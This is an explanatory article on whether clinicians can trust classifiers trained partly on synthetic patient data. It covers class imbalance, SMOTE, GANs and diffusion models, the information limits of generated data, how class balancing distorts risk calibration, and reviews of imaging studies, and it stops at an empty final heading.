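# Can clinicians trust synthetic training data in medical diagnosis, and what do explanation requirements change?

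## Synthetic patient data, class imbalance and the clinicians' objection

Synthetic patient data are artificial medical records or images that resemble real ones. Developers usually make them with a generator, a model that learns from real cases and then produces new ones. They add the new cases to the data used to train a second model, the classifier, to recognise a disease. They usually do this because real cases of the disease are scarce. A hospital that has scanned ten thousand people may hold only a few dozen scans of a rare tumour. Statisticians call such a dataset imbalanced and the rare outcome, usually the disease, the minority class.

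A clinician using the classifier sees only its output for the patient in the room. Many researchers expect clinicians to distrust a diagnosis based partly on patients who never existed, and to ask how the developers generated those patients and why the model decides as it does.

### Accuracy when few patients are ill

If 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds no disease. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) makes the same point with mammograms, in which about 98% of the pixels are normal, so guessing "normal" every time gives 98% accuracy. A trained model can be less accurate than that. On the mammography data behind the 2002 paper, a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always guessing "normal" reached 97.68%, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field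 that grew out of that paper.

Now suppose a second model, tested on the same 10,000 people, gives these results:

| | Model's label: ill | Model's label: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Patient is healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model labels ill, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it labels healthy, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of patients labeled ill who are ill, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. A clinician needs this last figure to judge how likely it is that a patient the model labels ill is ill. The model that labels everyone healthy has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, and its positive predictive value is undefined because it labels no one ill.

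The second model's accuracy is 94.85%, four points lower than the useless model's. A learning procedure that simply counts mistakes would select the useless model, which finds no ill patients, because it makes 100 errors rather than 515. Most modern classifiers output a risk between 0 and 1 and are not trained just by counting mistakes, but common software still labels a patient ill only if the risk is above 0.5, and few patients exceed that threshold when 1% are ill.

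Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who are ill, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \cdot (1 - \pi)}.$$

The second model's positive predictive value rises from 14% to 94% if half the patients tested are ill, and falls below 2% if one person in a thousand is ill, even though the model itself is unchanged. A developer who reports this figure from an artificially balanced test set is therefore reporting a value that would not hold in a real clinic.

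Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold chosen for counting a risk as "ill". Lowering it finds more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example contains 990,000 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.90 ranks 891,000 of them correctly. A model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Because AUC ignores both the threshold and the prevalence, it is convenient for comparing models but gives little indication of how many alarms will be false.

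A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients are actually ill, so that about one in ten patients given a 10% risk turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients very well and still be badly calibrated. Intharah and colleagues report that training on artificially balanced data tends to push predicted risks too high.

Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, found that clinical prediction models built on imbalanced data tend to do worse on the minority class. Developers can address this without synthetic patients by lowering the threshold for predicting disease or by making each missed case count for more during training. But these remedies don't add ill patients, and a hundred cases may not show all the forms a disease takes. Developers hope a generator will ease this shortage.

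### From real patients to a mixed training set

The order of the steps matters more than any other feature of the procedure, so the same 10,000 patients are worth following through it.

1. The developer splits the real patients, keeping, say, 2,000 of them (20 ill) for the final test and 8,000 (80 ill) for training. All scans of one person go to the same side.
2. The generator learns from the 8,000 training patients only.
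3. The developer draws new ill cases from the generator. Full balance with the 7,920 healthy training patients takes 7,840 of them, or 98 artificial cases for every real one. Many developers stop well short of this.
4. The developer mixes the artificial cases with the real training cases, and the classifier learns from the mixture.
5. The classifier then faces the 2,000 real patients of step 1, in their real proportions and without a single artificial case among them.

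The last step measures utility, which is how well a model trained partly on synthetic patients performs on real ones. A small test set makes this measurement imprecise. With 20 ill patients, each missed case lowers sensitivity by five percentage points. Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data (external validation) is a harder and more useful test, because a model can rely on quirks of one site's scanners or record-keeping.

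The most common mistake in this procedure is to create the synthetic cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. A synthetic case derived from a test patient closely resembles that patient, so a classifier trained on it has in effect already seen part of the answer. In *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2024) trained models in both the correct and the wrong order on 15 public datasets from radiomics, which converts scans into numerical features. The wrong order inflated the AUC by as much as 0.34, and the inflation grew with the class imbalance. In a further simulation, the outcomes were random, so no model could predict them. Models built in the wrong order still scored AUCs of up to 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for those built in the correct order.

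The experiment used older methods of adding cases, not neural generators, but the same reasoning applies to any generator that learns from patients who later appear in the test. Demircioğlu judged that 5 of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 had probably made the mistake of rebalancing before splitting the data. One earlier proof-of-concept study had reported an AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists cannot see on CT scans; Demircioğlu's rough correction lowers that to between 0.65 and 0.70. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of published uses across all fields, that 37% rebalance before splitting. *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study of several disease datasets, avoided the mistake by adding minority cases only to the training part of each split and leaving the test patients in their original proportions.

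### How the generators work

The oldest of the common methods, SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), involves no neural network. It picks an ill patient $x_i$, finds that patient's five nearest neighbours among the other ill patients, chooses one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a new case somewhere on the straight line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ drawn at random between 0 and 1.}$$

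If one patient is 62 with a blood albumin of 30 grams per litre, the other is 70 with 34, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the new patient is 64 with an albumin of 31. Chawla and colleagues preferred this to copying the ill patients, because copies made their decision trees fit ever smaller regions around the same few points. The method suits tables of measurements better than categories, since there is no halfway point between two blood groups, and for that reason the 2026 chronic disease study used plain copying instead. Applying the method to the raw pixels of two scans would produce something like a double exposure.

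A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns from all the training cases together. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two neural networks against each other and compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an artificial case $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a case, real or artificial, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pursues a single quantity in opposite directions:

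$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real cases $x$ in the first term and over random inputs $z$ in the second. The first term is highest when the discriminator gives real cases a probability near 1, and the second when it gives artificial cases a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it. $G$ affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing cases that $D$ scores as real. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the generator's objective slightly, because early in training its output is so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects all of it, and the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve.

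They prove that, for a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and artificial cases at $x$. Where real cases are twice as dense as artificial ones, it outputs two thirds. The generator does best when it matches the real distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere and can no longer tell real cases from artificial ones. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step, and real training guarantees neither.

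A GAN can fail through mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same output. *A Narrative Review of GAN-Based Synthetic Data Generation in Disease Prediction* (Ganesan and Somasiri, 2026) notes that the risk is greatest when data are scarce, as they usually are in rare disease. A GAN also has no explicit formula for the distribution it has learned, so it can't directly give the probability of a particular artificial patient.

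Diffusion models take a different route. In the forward phase, which involves no learning, the procedure blurs each real case with a little random noise, over and over:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1 - \beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise and $\beta_t$ is small, typically rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, as *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) sets out. After enough steps only noise remains. A neural network then learns to undo the steps, commonly by predicting the noise in a corrupted image so that the procedure can subtract it. To make a new image, the developer starts from pure noise and runs the learned reversal from end to end, a process that *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes for medical scans.

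Images and tabular records need different versions of these tools. For X-rays, CT and pathology slides, developers have mostly used GANs with convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together, and more recently diffusion models. Health records mix ages, blood values, categories and thousands of yes-or-no diagnosis codes, and the original GAN handles the discrete entries badly. An early solution, medGAN, added an autoencoder, a network that compresses the codes into continuous numbers and converts them back. The later CTGAN was designed for tables that mix continuous and categorical columns. Conditional versions of both image and tabular generators take the diagnosis as an extra input, so a developer can train on healthy and ill patients together and then generate data for ill patients only.

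Records are also harder to check than images. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (Ghosheh, Li and Zhu, 2022) points out that people can judge an image by looking at it, but have no similarly quick way to check a row of codes and laboratory values. A radiologist may notice a rib that ends in mid-air, while a combination of three drugs and a potassium level that no real patient would show can go unnoticed in a table.

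The field has still grown quickly. Of the publications that Intharah and colleagues screened, 561 proposed a learned generator for minority cases, and 418 of those were from 2023 or later.

### The objection

In *A review of ensemble learning and data augmentation models*, Khan, Chaudhari and Chandra (2023) tested combinations of ensemble classifiers, which pool the outputs of many simpler models, and methods for adding minority cases. They wrote that medical practitioners may object to synthetic data from models such as GANs because "it is not clear how the synthetic data is generated". They added that GANs share a bad reputation with deepfakes, the fabricated pictures and voices that people use to impersonate others, and that it would be hard to convince practitioners to accept a diagnostic system that relies on deepfake technology.

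Khan and colleagues offered this as a prediction. They surveyed no clinicians, so their review leaves open whether clinicians do object, and their experiments used benchmark data on glass, yeast, *E. coli* and abalone, not patients. The prediction is still plausible, and it contains two complaints that need different answers.

The complaint about deepfakes is mostly about terminology. *A comprehensive review of deepfakes in medical imaging* (Pradeepan, Raj and George, 2025) uses the term for artificial scans in general, and lists uses in research and teaching alongside misdiagnosis and data manipulation. The technique can be the same in every case. Someone who inserts a fabricated tumour into a patient's file deceives the doctor who reads it, but a developer who adds labelled artificial tumours to a training set deceives nobody if they disclose it. The complaint still has some force when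 they don't, since a clinician who learns of the artificial cases by accident has some reason to feel misled.

The complaint about obscurity can be read in two ways. If it means that nobody can say how the data was made, it is wrong, because the training procedure of a GAN fits in one formula and a developer can state how many real cases went in and how many artificial ones came out. If it means that each case should be traceable to its source, it is justified for GANs but not for SMOTE. A developer can name the two patients behind any SMOTE case and the value of $\lambda$ used to interpolate between them, but no such list exists for a GAN image, because every training case helped to shape the network that produced it.

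The review's wording also allows a third reading. The passage opens with the need, in medical diagnosis, to know how a model reached its decision, and it recommends tree-based classifiers because users can read their rules. It then turns to how the data were produced. These are separate requests, and "explain" can mean either. A prediction explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, such as a heatmap over the part of a scan that raised the score, or a list of the laboratory values that mattered most. Data provenance is a record of where the training data came from and how the developers made it, including which generator they used. Fahad, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, list explainability techniques and provenance tracking of synthetic data as distinct safeguards.

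An explanation of how a model reaches its decisions can't replace a record of its training data, nor can the record replace the explanation. A decision tree trained on 80 real ill patients and 7,840 synthetic ones displays all its rules, but a clinician reading them could not tell that 99% of the ill patients in the training data were synthetic. Even a complete record of the generator, its version and its 80 source patients would not help the clinician understand why the alarm went off for a particular patient.

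Clinicians may be asked to trust a single synthetic case, the whole training set or the finished device. Trust in a single case depends on its fidelity, or how closely it resembles a real one, which a specialist can judge by eye if the case is an image. Trust in a training set also depends on coverage, or how much of the disease's real variety the set reproduces. A collapsed generator can produce thousands of convincing images of the same tumour, and a radiologist who looks at them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Only the device is used on patients, and the direct evidence about it is its sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and calibration on real people. It may do well on all four after training on crude synthetic images, or do badly after training on realistic ones.

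## Theory: what generated cases can and cannot add

A developer with 80 ill patients in the training set can generate 7,840 synthetic ones in an afternoon. Whether these cases help depends on what went into them, and a generator trained only on the training set has no inputs beyond those data, its design and random numbers.

### The information argument

The disease as it occurs in the population determines, with some luck, which 80 patients reach the hospital. Their data determine the generator, and the generator, fed with random numbers, determines the artificial cases. The disease therefore affects the artificial cases only through the training set. Information about it can get lost at each stage, but none can enter along the way. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

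$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

Here $X$ is the disease in the population, $D$ is the training set and $Z$ is anything the developer computes from $D$. Mutual information, $I$, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) shows that random numbers unconnected to the disease carry no information about it, so they leave the bound unchanged even though they make every generated case new. Suppose 2% of people with a tumour have an unusual variant. The chance that none of the 80 training patients has it is $0.98^{80}$, or about 20%. In that case, the generator might still produce something like the variant by accident, but the data would provide no way to tell it from an anatomical impossibility.

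Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a version of this for statistical estimates. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset can be used to estimate an unknown quantity $\theta$. Suppose 3 of 10 patients carry a mutation and $\theta$ is the share of carriers among all patients with the disease. The probability of that sample is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)^7$, which is highest at 0.3. A generator fitted to the 10 patients produces carriers 30% of the time, so the probability of 1,000 records with 300 carriers is proportional to $0.3^{300} \times 0.7^{700}$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Multiplying the first expression by this number changes the height of the curve but not its shape, so the estimate of $\theta$ is no more precise than before. The general proof works the same way. An analyst who ignored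 where the records came from would instead use $\theta^{303}(1-\theta)^{707}$, which also peaks at 0.3 but is about ten times narrower.

As Dale and colleagues point out, statisticians already accept this for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the observed patients at random many times. A million redraws do not make the original study more precise. The proof also applies when a hospital receives only artificial records, without the original patient data. Those records contain at most as much information as the original sample, and possibly none. For example, a generator that ignores its input and always draws from the same bell curve produces records with no information about the disease. A hospital that does not know how many real patients the generator used cannot tell how informative the records are.

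### Ten patients and a thousand records

The standard error of a mean is its typical distance from the true value, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. For 10 patients that is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32 standard deviations. If a generator fitted to those 10 patients produces 1,000 records and an analyst treats them as real, the software divides by $\sqrt{1000}$ and gives 0.03, a tenth of the correct value. For blood albumin with a standard deviation of 5 grams per litre, the 95% interval would extend only 0.3 grams per litre either side of the mean, when it should extend about 3.1.

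The mean of the 1,000 records is very close to the mean of the 10 patients and carries over any error in it. Drawing the records adds a little noise, so the true standard error rises slightly, from 0.316 to about 0.318. Drawing ten million records would remove the added noise but leave the 0.316. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) splits the error in the same way, into a sampling part that more generated samples remove and a part fixed by the generator. In its experiments, the estimates stopped improving once only the generator's part remained.

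Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) use nearly the same numbers in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* to warn about medical records. They write that generating 1,000 patients from ten Native American individuals assumes that a diverse population is homogeneous and creates a false sense of statistical reliability. They call the resulting confidence in a model "synthetic trust". Their article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment, but the arithmetic supports their warning.

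The tenfold error affects anyone who computes a confidence interval or a prevalence from the enlarged dataset. It does not affect a developer who uses the generated records only for training and then counts mistakes on real test patients, because the uncertainty of that count depends on the number of real patients tested. Generated records can therefore be worthless for estimating a mean and still improve a classifier.

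### Where a gain can still come from

The inequality limits how much a classifier can learn about the disease from the training set. Classifiers can learn less than this limit, and a network with millions of parameters trained on 80 ill patients usually learns much less. Artificial cases can therefore improve a classifier without adding information about patients. They can also add information if the generator has learned from something besides the training set.

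Pretraining is the most obvious way to add outside information to synthetic data. A diffusion model first trained on millions of other images, or on unlabelled scans from other hospitals, has information about anatomy and scanners that the classifier never received. A radiologist who discards implausible generated scans also adds information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* calls a procedure "information-closed" when no outside information enters, and argues that synthetic data can be effective only when the procedure is open.

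Part of the reported success of generated images probably comes from this route. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, note that many influential studies used text-to-image generators pretrained on huge collections, and that on everyday photographs, real images retrieved from those collections could match or beat the generated ones. A developer with access to the collection might do as well without the generator. Kua and Song therefore trained every generator from scratch on the classifier's own training data. Accuracy rose in some combinations of generator and classifier and fell in others, so generated images can help even without outside data, and the strict reading of the criterion is too strong for classifiers.

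Gains in a closed procedure have to come from assumptions or from easier training. Every generator has assumptions built in. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes GANs as treating the collected data as a sample from a hypothetical population and interpolating between the observed cases, not extrapolating beyond them. SMOTE explicitly assumes that any case between two ill patients is also ill. That is often reasonable, but a patient with an overactive thyroid and one with an underactive thyroid both have thyroid disease, and someone with hormone levels halfway between theirs would be healthy. SMOTE interpolates between nearest neighbours, and with few patients in the data, the nearest neighbour can easily belong to the other group.

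A correct assumption can substitute for data from additional patients. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotated images. A developer who knows that an object remains the same object upside down can add rotated copies, so the classifier doesn't have to learn this from collected data. They also describe a record of coin tosses in which a fault drops every second head. An analyst who knows this can put the missing heads back. The invented observations are justified only because the analyst knows something that is not in the record.

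Easier training is a separate effect that explains how generated cases can outperform plain copies. Training adjusts a network after each small batch of cases, using the average of the adjustments computed for each case. If the developer copies ill patients, the same patient can appear twice in a batch, which makes the average noisier. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) shows that with independent generated images the variance of the average is at most $\sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance for a single image and $B$ is the batch size, while copies add a further term. However, the images are independent only as draws from the generator, and all 7,840 still derive from the same 80 patients.

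*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* describes the combined effect as a trade of variance for bias. Estimates based on the generator vary less from one sample of patients to the next, but they are all biased towards the generator's errors. A little of this trade helps a classifier that would otherwise memorise its few ill patients, but too much hurts it. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives an optimal ratio of synthetic to real cases, which depends on how far apart the two distributions are, and predicts that test error falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows. Full balance in the example would require 98 artificial ill patients for each real one, and nothing in that theory suggests that this ratio is near the optimum.

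One limit Kua and Song put on the trade is the total variation distance between real and generated cases, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If 5% of real melanomas lack pigment and the generator never produces one without pigment, the distance among melanomas is at least 0.05. A classifier's error rates on real and generated cases can differ by at most this distance. If the distance is exactly 0.05, a classifier with a 10% error rate on generated melanomas could therefore have an error rate of up to 15% on real ones.

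The other limit is the gap between the classifier trained on real data alone and the best classifier of its type. If their error rates are 12% and 9%, generated cases can reduce the error rate by at most three percentage points, however many are added. Generated cases should thus help most when they are close to the real ones and the original classifier is still far from the best. The trends in Kua and Song's experiments mostly fit this, but the theory did not predict the size of the gains. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping or cropping real images, also achieved most of the largest gains.

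### Risk scores after balancing

Even if artificial patients were indistinguishable from real ones, adding enough ill ones that half the training set is ill would distort the classifier's risk scores, because the classifier would learn that half of all patients are ill.

Bayes' rule says how to undo this. The odds of disease are the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy. For any patient, the odds after the examination equal the odds before it times a factor that measures how much more common these findings are among the ill than among the healthy. Balancing changes only the odds before the examination. If $s$ is the classifier's score, $\pi_t$ the share of ill patients in the training set and $\pi$ the share in the clinic, the corrected risk $p$ satisfies

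$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}.$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derives one for any number of diagnoses.

If 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease and the training set is balanced to 50%, the training odds are 1 and the clinic's odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Adjusting the scores to the clinic's prevalence therefore divides each score's odds by 49.

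| Score from the balanced model | Odds | Corrected odds | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.048 | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.184 | 15.5% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 1 | 50% |

A clinician who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of disease overestimates the risk almost sixfold. A score of 0.5 means the examination left the patient's estimated risk at 2%, the same as for any patient who comes in.

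Saerens and colleagues propose a way to estimate prevalence when a clinic does not know its own. Their method corrects the new patients' scores using a guessed prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class from an artificial dataset and applied it to test sets in which only 10% of cases belonged to one class. The method estimated that share at 14.7%. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

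All of this assumes that ill patients in the training set resemble ill patients in the clinic, that the same holds for healthy patients, and that only the proportions differ. Randomly copying or deleting patients roughly preserves that resemblance, but a generator may not. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of healthy people and 30% of ill ones, but the generator gives it to 45% of the artificial ill patients, who make up nearly all the ill cases in the training set. The classifier learns that the finding multiplies the odds of illness by 4.5, when the right factor is 3. At 2% prevalence, the corrected risk comes out at 8.4% instead of 5.8%, because the formula corrects for the distortion from balancing but not for the generator's exaggeration.

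### Simulated harm

Two simulation studies measured how balancing affects risk scores, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression, a standard formula that converts a weighted sum of measurements into a risk. Its 24 scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an event (the disease or outcome to predict) in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. The study simulated 2,000 training sets for each scenario and tested the resulting models on 100,000 further simulated patients. It compared models trained on the untouched data with models trained on data balanced by undersampling (discarding healthy patients at random), oversampling (copying ill patients at random) or SMOTE.

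The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the logarithm of the predicted odds to make the predictions right on average. Zero is ideal, and negative values mean that the model overestimates risk. Without balancing, the median intercept stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, it fell steeply. The change was about $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$, which is what the formula predicts from the change in prevalence alone.

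| Patients with the event | Shift the formula predicts | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Balancing bought nothing in return. The median AUC on the untouched data was never lower than after any of the three corrections.

The same paper includes a case study of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary; 20% of the tumours were malignant. Every model reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the models trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the data or lowering the cut-off to 0.192 (the share of cancers in the training data) raised sensitivity to 69–75% and reduced specificity from 96% to 74–78%. The balanced models also overestimated risk so much that, on a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary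 ones, referring every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm than referring nobody.

More flexible methods might respond differently than logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, a preprint that appeared in a journal the following year. The algorithms included random forests (which average many decision trees), support vector machines (which look for the widest gap between two classes) and two methods with balancing built in. The team combined each algorithm with four corrections and with none, which gave 30 models, and ran them through 18 scenarios with 2,000 simulated datasets each. Events occurred in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients.

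On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than its unbalanced counterpart, and balanced models generally overestimated risk. Balancing had mixed effects on how well the models ranked patients. When the event rate was 2%, every imbalance correction improved the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but worsened that of XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Even the unbalanced models had unstable calibration at this rate, though they were well calibrated on average. Carriero and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 34,098 real intensive-care patients, training on 976 of them to predict death within 90 days. Every model that used a correction overestimated the risk.

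Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Copying their records until the two classes were the same size left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but moved the calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.27. The formula predicts a shift of −3.2.

### Repairing the scores

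This distortion is predictable, and much of the evidence suggests that it is easy to fix. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted the intercept of their balanced models on the original data, and the median returned to between −0.07 and 0.03 in almost every scenario. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, corrected the predictions directly for the changed class proportions. In their simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

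Refitting the intercept is not enough when balancing has also changed the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. A new intercept cannot correct the slope because it moves all predictions up or down together. Carriero and colleagues refitted every model's intercept, which brought it to zero in every run but left the slopes unchanged. Oversampling and SMOTE had lowered the slopes of most algorithms when the event rate was 2%. In the diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE combined with AutoGluon, a tool that builds and combines models automatically, reduced the AUC from 0.84 to 0.73 and the slope from 0.98 to 0.17. A new intercept would not restore the AUC either, because shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves the ranking of patients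 unchanged.

Moving the cut-off fixes less than recalibration does. At 2% prevalence, a clinic that wants to act on any risk above 10% can apply a cut-off of 0.845 to the balanced model's scores, and its decisions will be right if the generated cases were faithful. The displayed risk will still be wrong, which matters if the clinician reads it out to the patient or combines it with other findings.

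Even perfect recalibration only makes a model as good as one trained on the unbalanced data, unless balancing improved how well the model ranks patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only when the ranking improves.

### When to balance at all

Balancing the classes and then cutting at 0.5 decides which errors are acceptable, although developers seldom describe it that way. Elkan shows how many healthy patients to keep in the training data so that a cut-off of 0.5 is equivalent to any other risk threshold. By the same formula, full balance at 2% prevalence is equivalent to acting on every risk above 2%, which accepts up to 49 false alarms for each ill patient found. That might suit a cheap blood test but clearly not surgery. Setting the threshold directly on a calibrated model lets the clinic choose the trade-off and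 change it later without retraining.

Some learning methods do need help with rare classes. Elkan gives the example of a decision tree that is grown and then pruned by a standard procedure. If nearly all patients are healthy, pruning often reduces the tree to a single rule that classifies everyone as healthy. Elkan recommends less pruning and better probability estimates, and argues that the balance of the data has little effect on how the tree is grown. The gains Carriero and colleagues found for support vector machines and random forests are another exception, although they often came with worse calibration.

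Khan and colleagues' benchmark results look more favourable, since combining data augmentation with ensembles significantly improved classification. Some improvements of this kind are threshold effects. The F1 score, a common measure for imbalanced data, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value at one cut-off, so balancing the classes can raise it without improving how the model ranks patients.

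Neither simulation study tested a GAN or a diffusion model, and both used tabular data with at most 24 predictors. Andersen and colleagues tested only complete balance and warn that their results may not extend to extremely small or highly imbalanced datasets, such as those for rare diseases. A network that learns its own features from scans may gain more from varied cases of illness than a formula that uses eight blood values does. The evidence against balancing is therefore strong for ordinary clinical risk models but limited for imaging.

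Developers can also add generated cases without balancing the classes, although they usually do both together. The possible benefits of generated cases, from pretraining, sound assumptions or steadier training, do not require equal classes. A developer can generate healthy and ill patients in their natural proportions, which leaves the prevalence unchanged. If more ill cases are needed, the developer can give each generated case less weight in training. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) lists weighting and calibration among the optional steps for combining real and synthetic records. With 80 real ill patients and 7,840 generated ones weighted at 1/98 each, the ill patients count as 160, and the classifier learns from a prevalence of 2% instead of 50%.

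## Training experiments: does adding generated cases improve diagnosis?

Theory does not predict how much a classifier gains from generated cases, so researchers train it with and without them and test both versions on real patients. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviews 160 peer-reviewed studies of this kind on medical images, published between January 2020 and September 2025. About three quarters of them used GANs, and 28 used diffusion models.

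### What 160 imaging studies report

Adding synthetic images to the real ones improved the median result on every common measure. Dice, a segmentation score, measures how much a model's outline of a tumour or organ overlaps the expert's.

| Measure | Median change after adding synthetic images |
|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | +7.8% |
| F1 score | +5.5% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
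| AUC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice | +1.2% |

These percentages are relative to the starting value, so the absolute gains are smaller. An AUC of 0.80 that rises by 4.0% becomes 0.83. A sensitivity of 80% that rises by 5.3% becomes about 84%, or less than one extra patient found in a test set with 20 ill patients.

Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. Their median Dice was 10.2% lower, and their AUC was also clearly lower. On this evidence, synthetic images can supplement real ones but not replace them.

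Two reviewers rated each study's methods in seven areas, including how well the study separated the data used for generation from the data used for testing. They judged 60 studies (38%) to be of low concern overall, 67 of some concern and 33 of high concern. The 38% is approximate, because the team had to devise its own criteria and the reviewers agreed on only 55% of their ratings before discussing them. The most common weakness was statistical reporting. More than 80% of the studies gave incomplete information on sample size and variation, so the team could not calculate a weighted average. In the medians, a comparison on a handful of patients counts as much as one on thousands, and a study with several comparisons counts several times.

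### Why the medians probably overstate the gain

A team whose synthetic images fail to help has less reason to write a paper, and journals have less reason to publish it. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues did not estimate how many such failures are missing from the literature. The usual check, a search for small studies with suspiciously large effects, requires measures of variation that most of these studies did not report. The review also excluded preprints, where several of the null results below appeared.

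Weak baselines also inflate the medians. Several studies had no clearly matched model trained on the original data, so their gains could come from some other change. Even a matched baseline can be so poor that almost any other model would beat it. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, the baseline classifier for signs of bone metastases was trained on 181 real scans and reached AUCs between 0.487 and 0.626 on four external patient groups. An AUC of 0.487 is no better than random guessing. Raising it to 0.60 would count as a 23% improvement, almost six times the review's median. But when comparing a patient who has these signs with one who doesn't, the resulting model would still give the patient without them the higher score 40% of the time.

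A third source of inflation is reporting the best of many attempts. Suppose synthetic images have no effect on a classifier's accuracy, which varies between training runs with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A team that tries eight amounts of synthetic data and reports the best result will find a gain of about 1.4 points on average. The team can avoid this error by choosing the amount on a separate validation set and then measuring accuracy once on the test patients.

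### What a fair test needs

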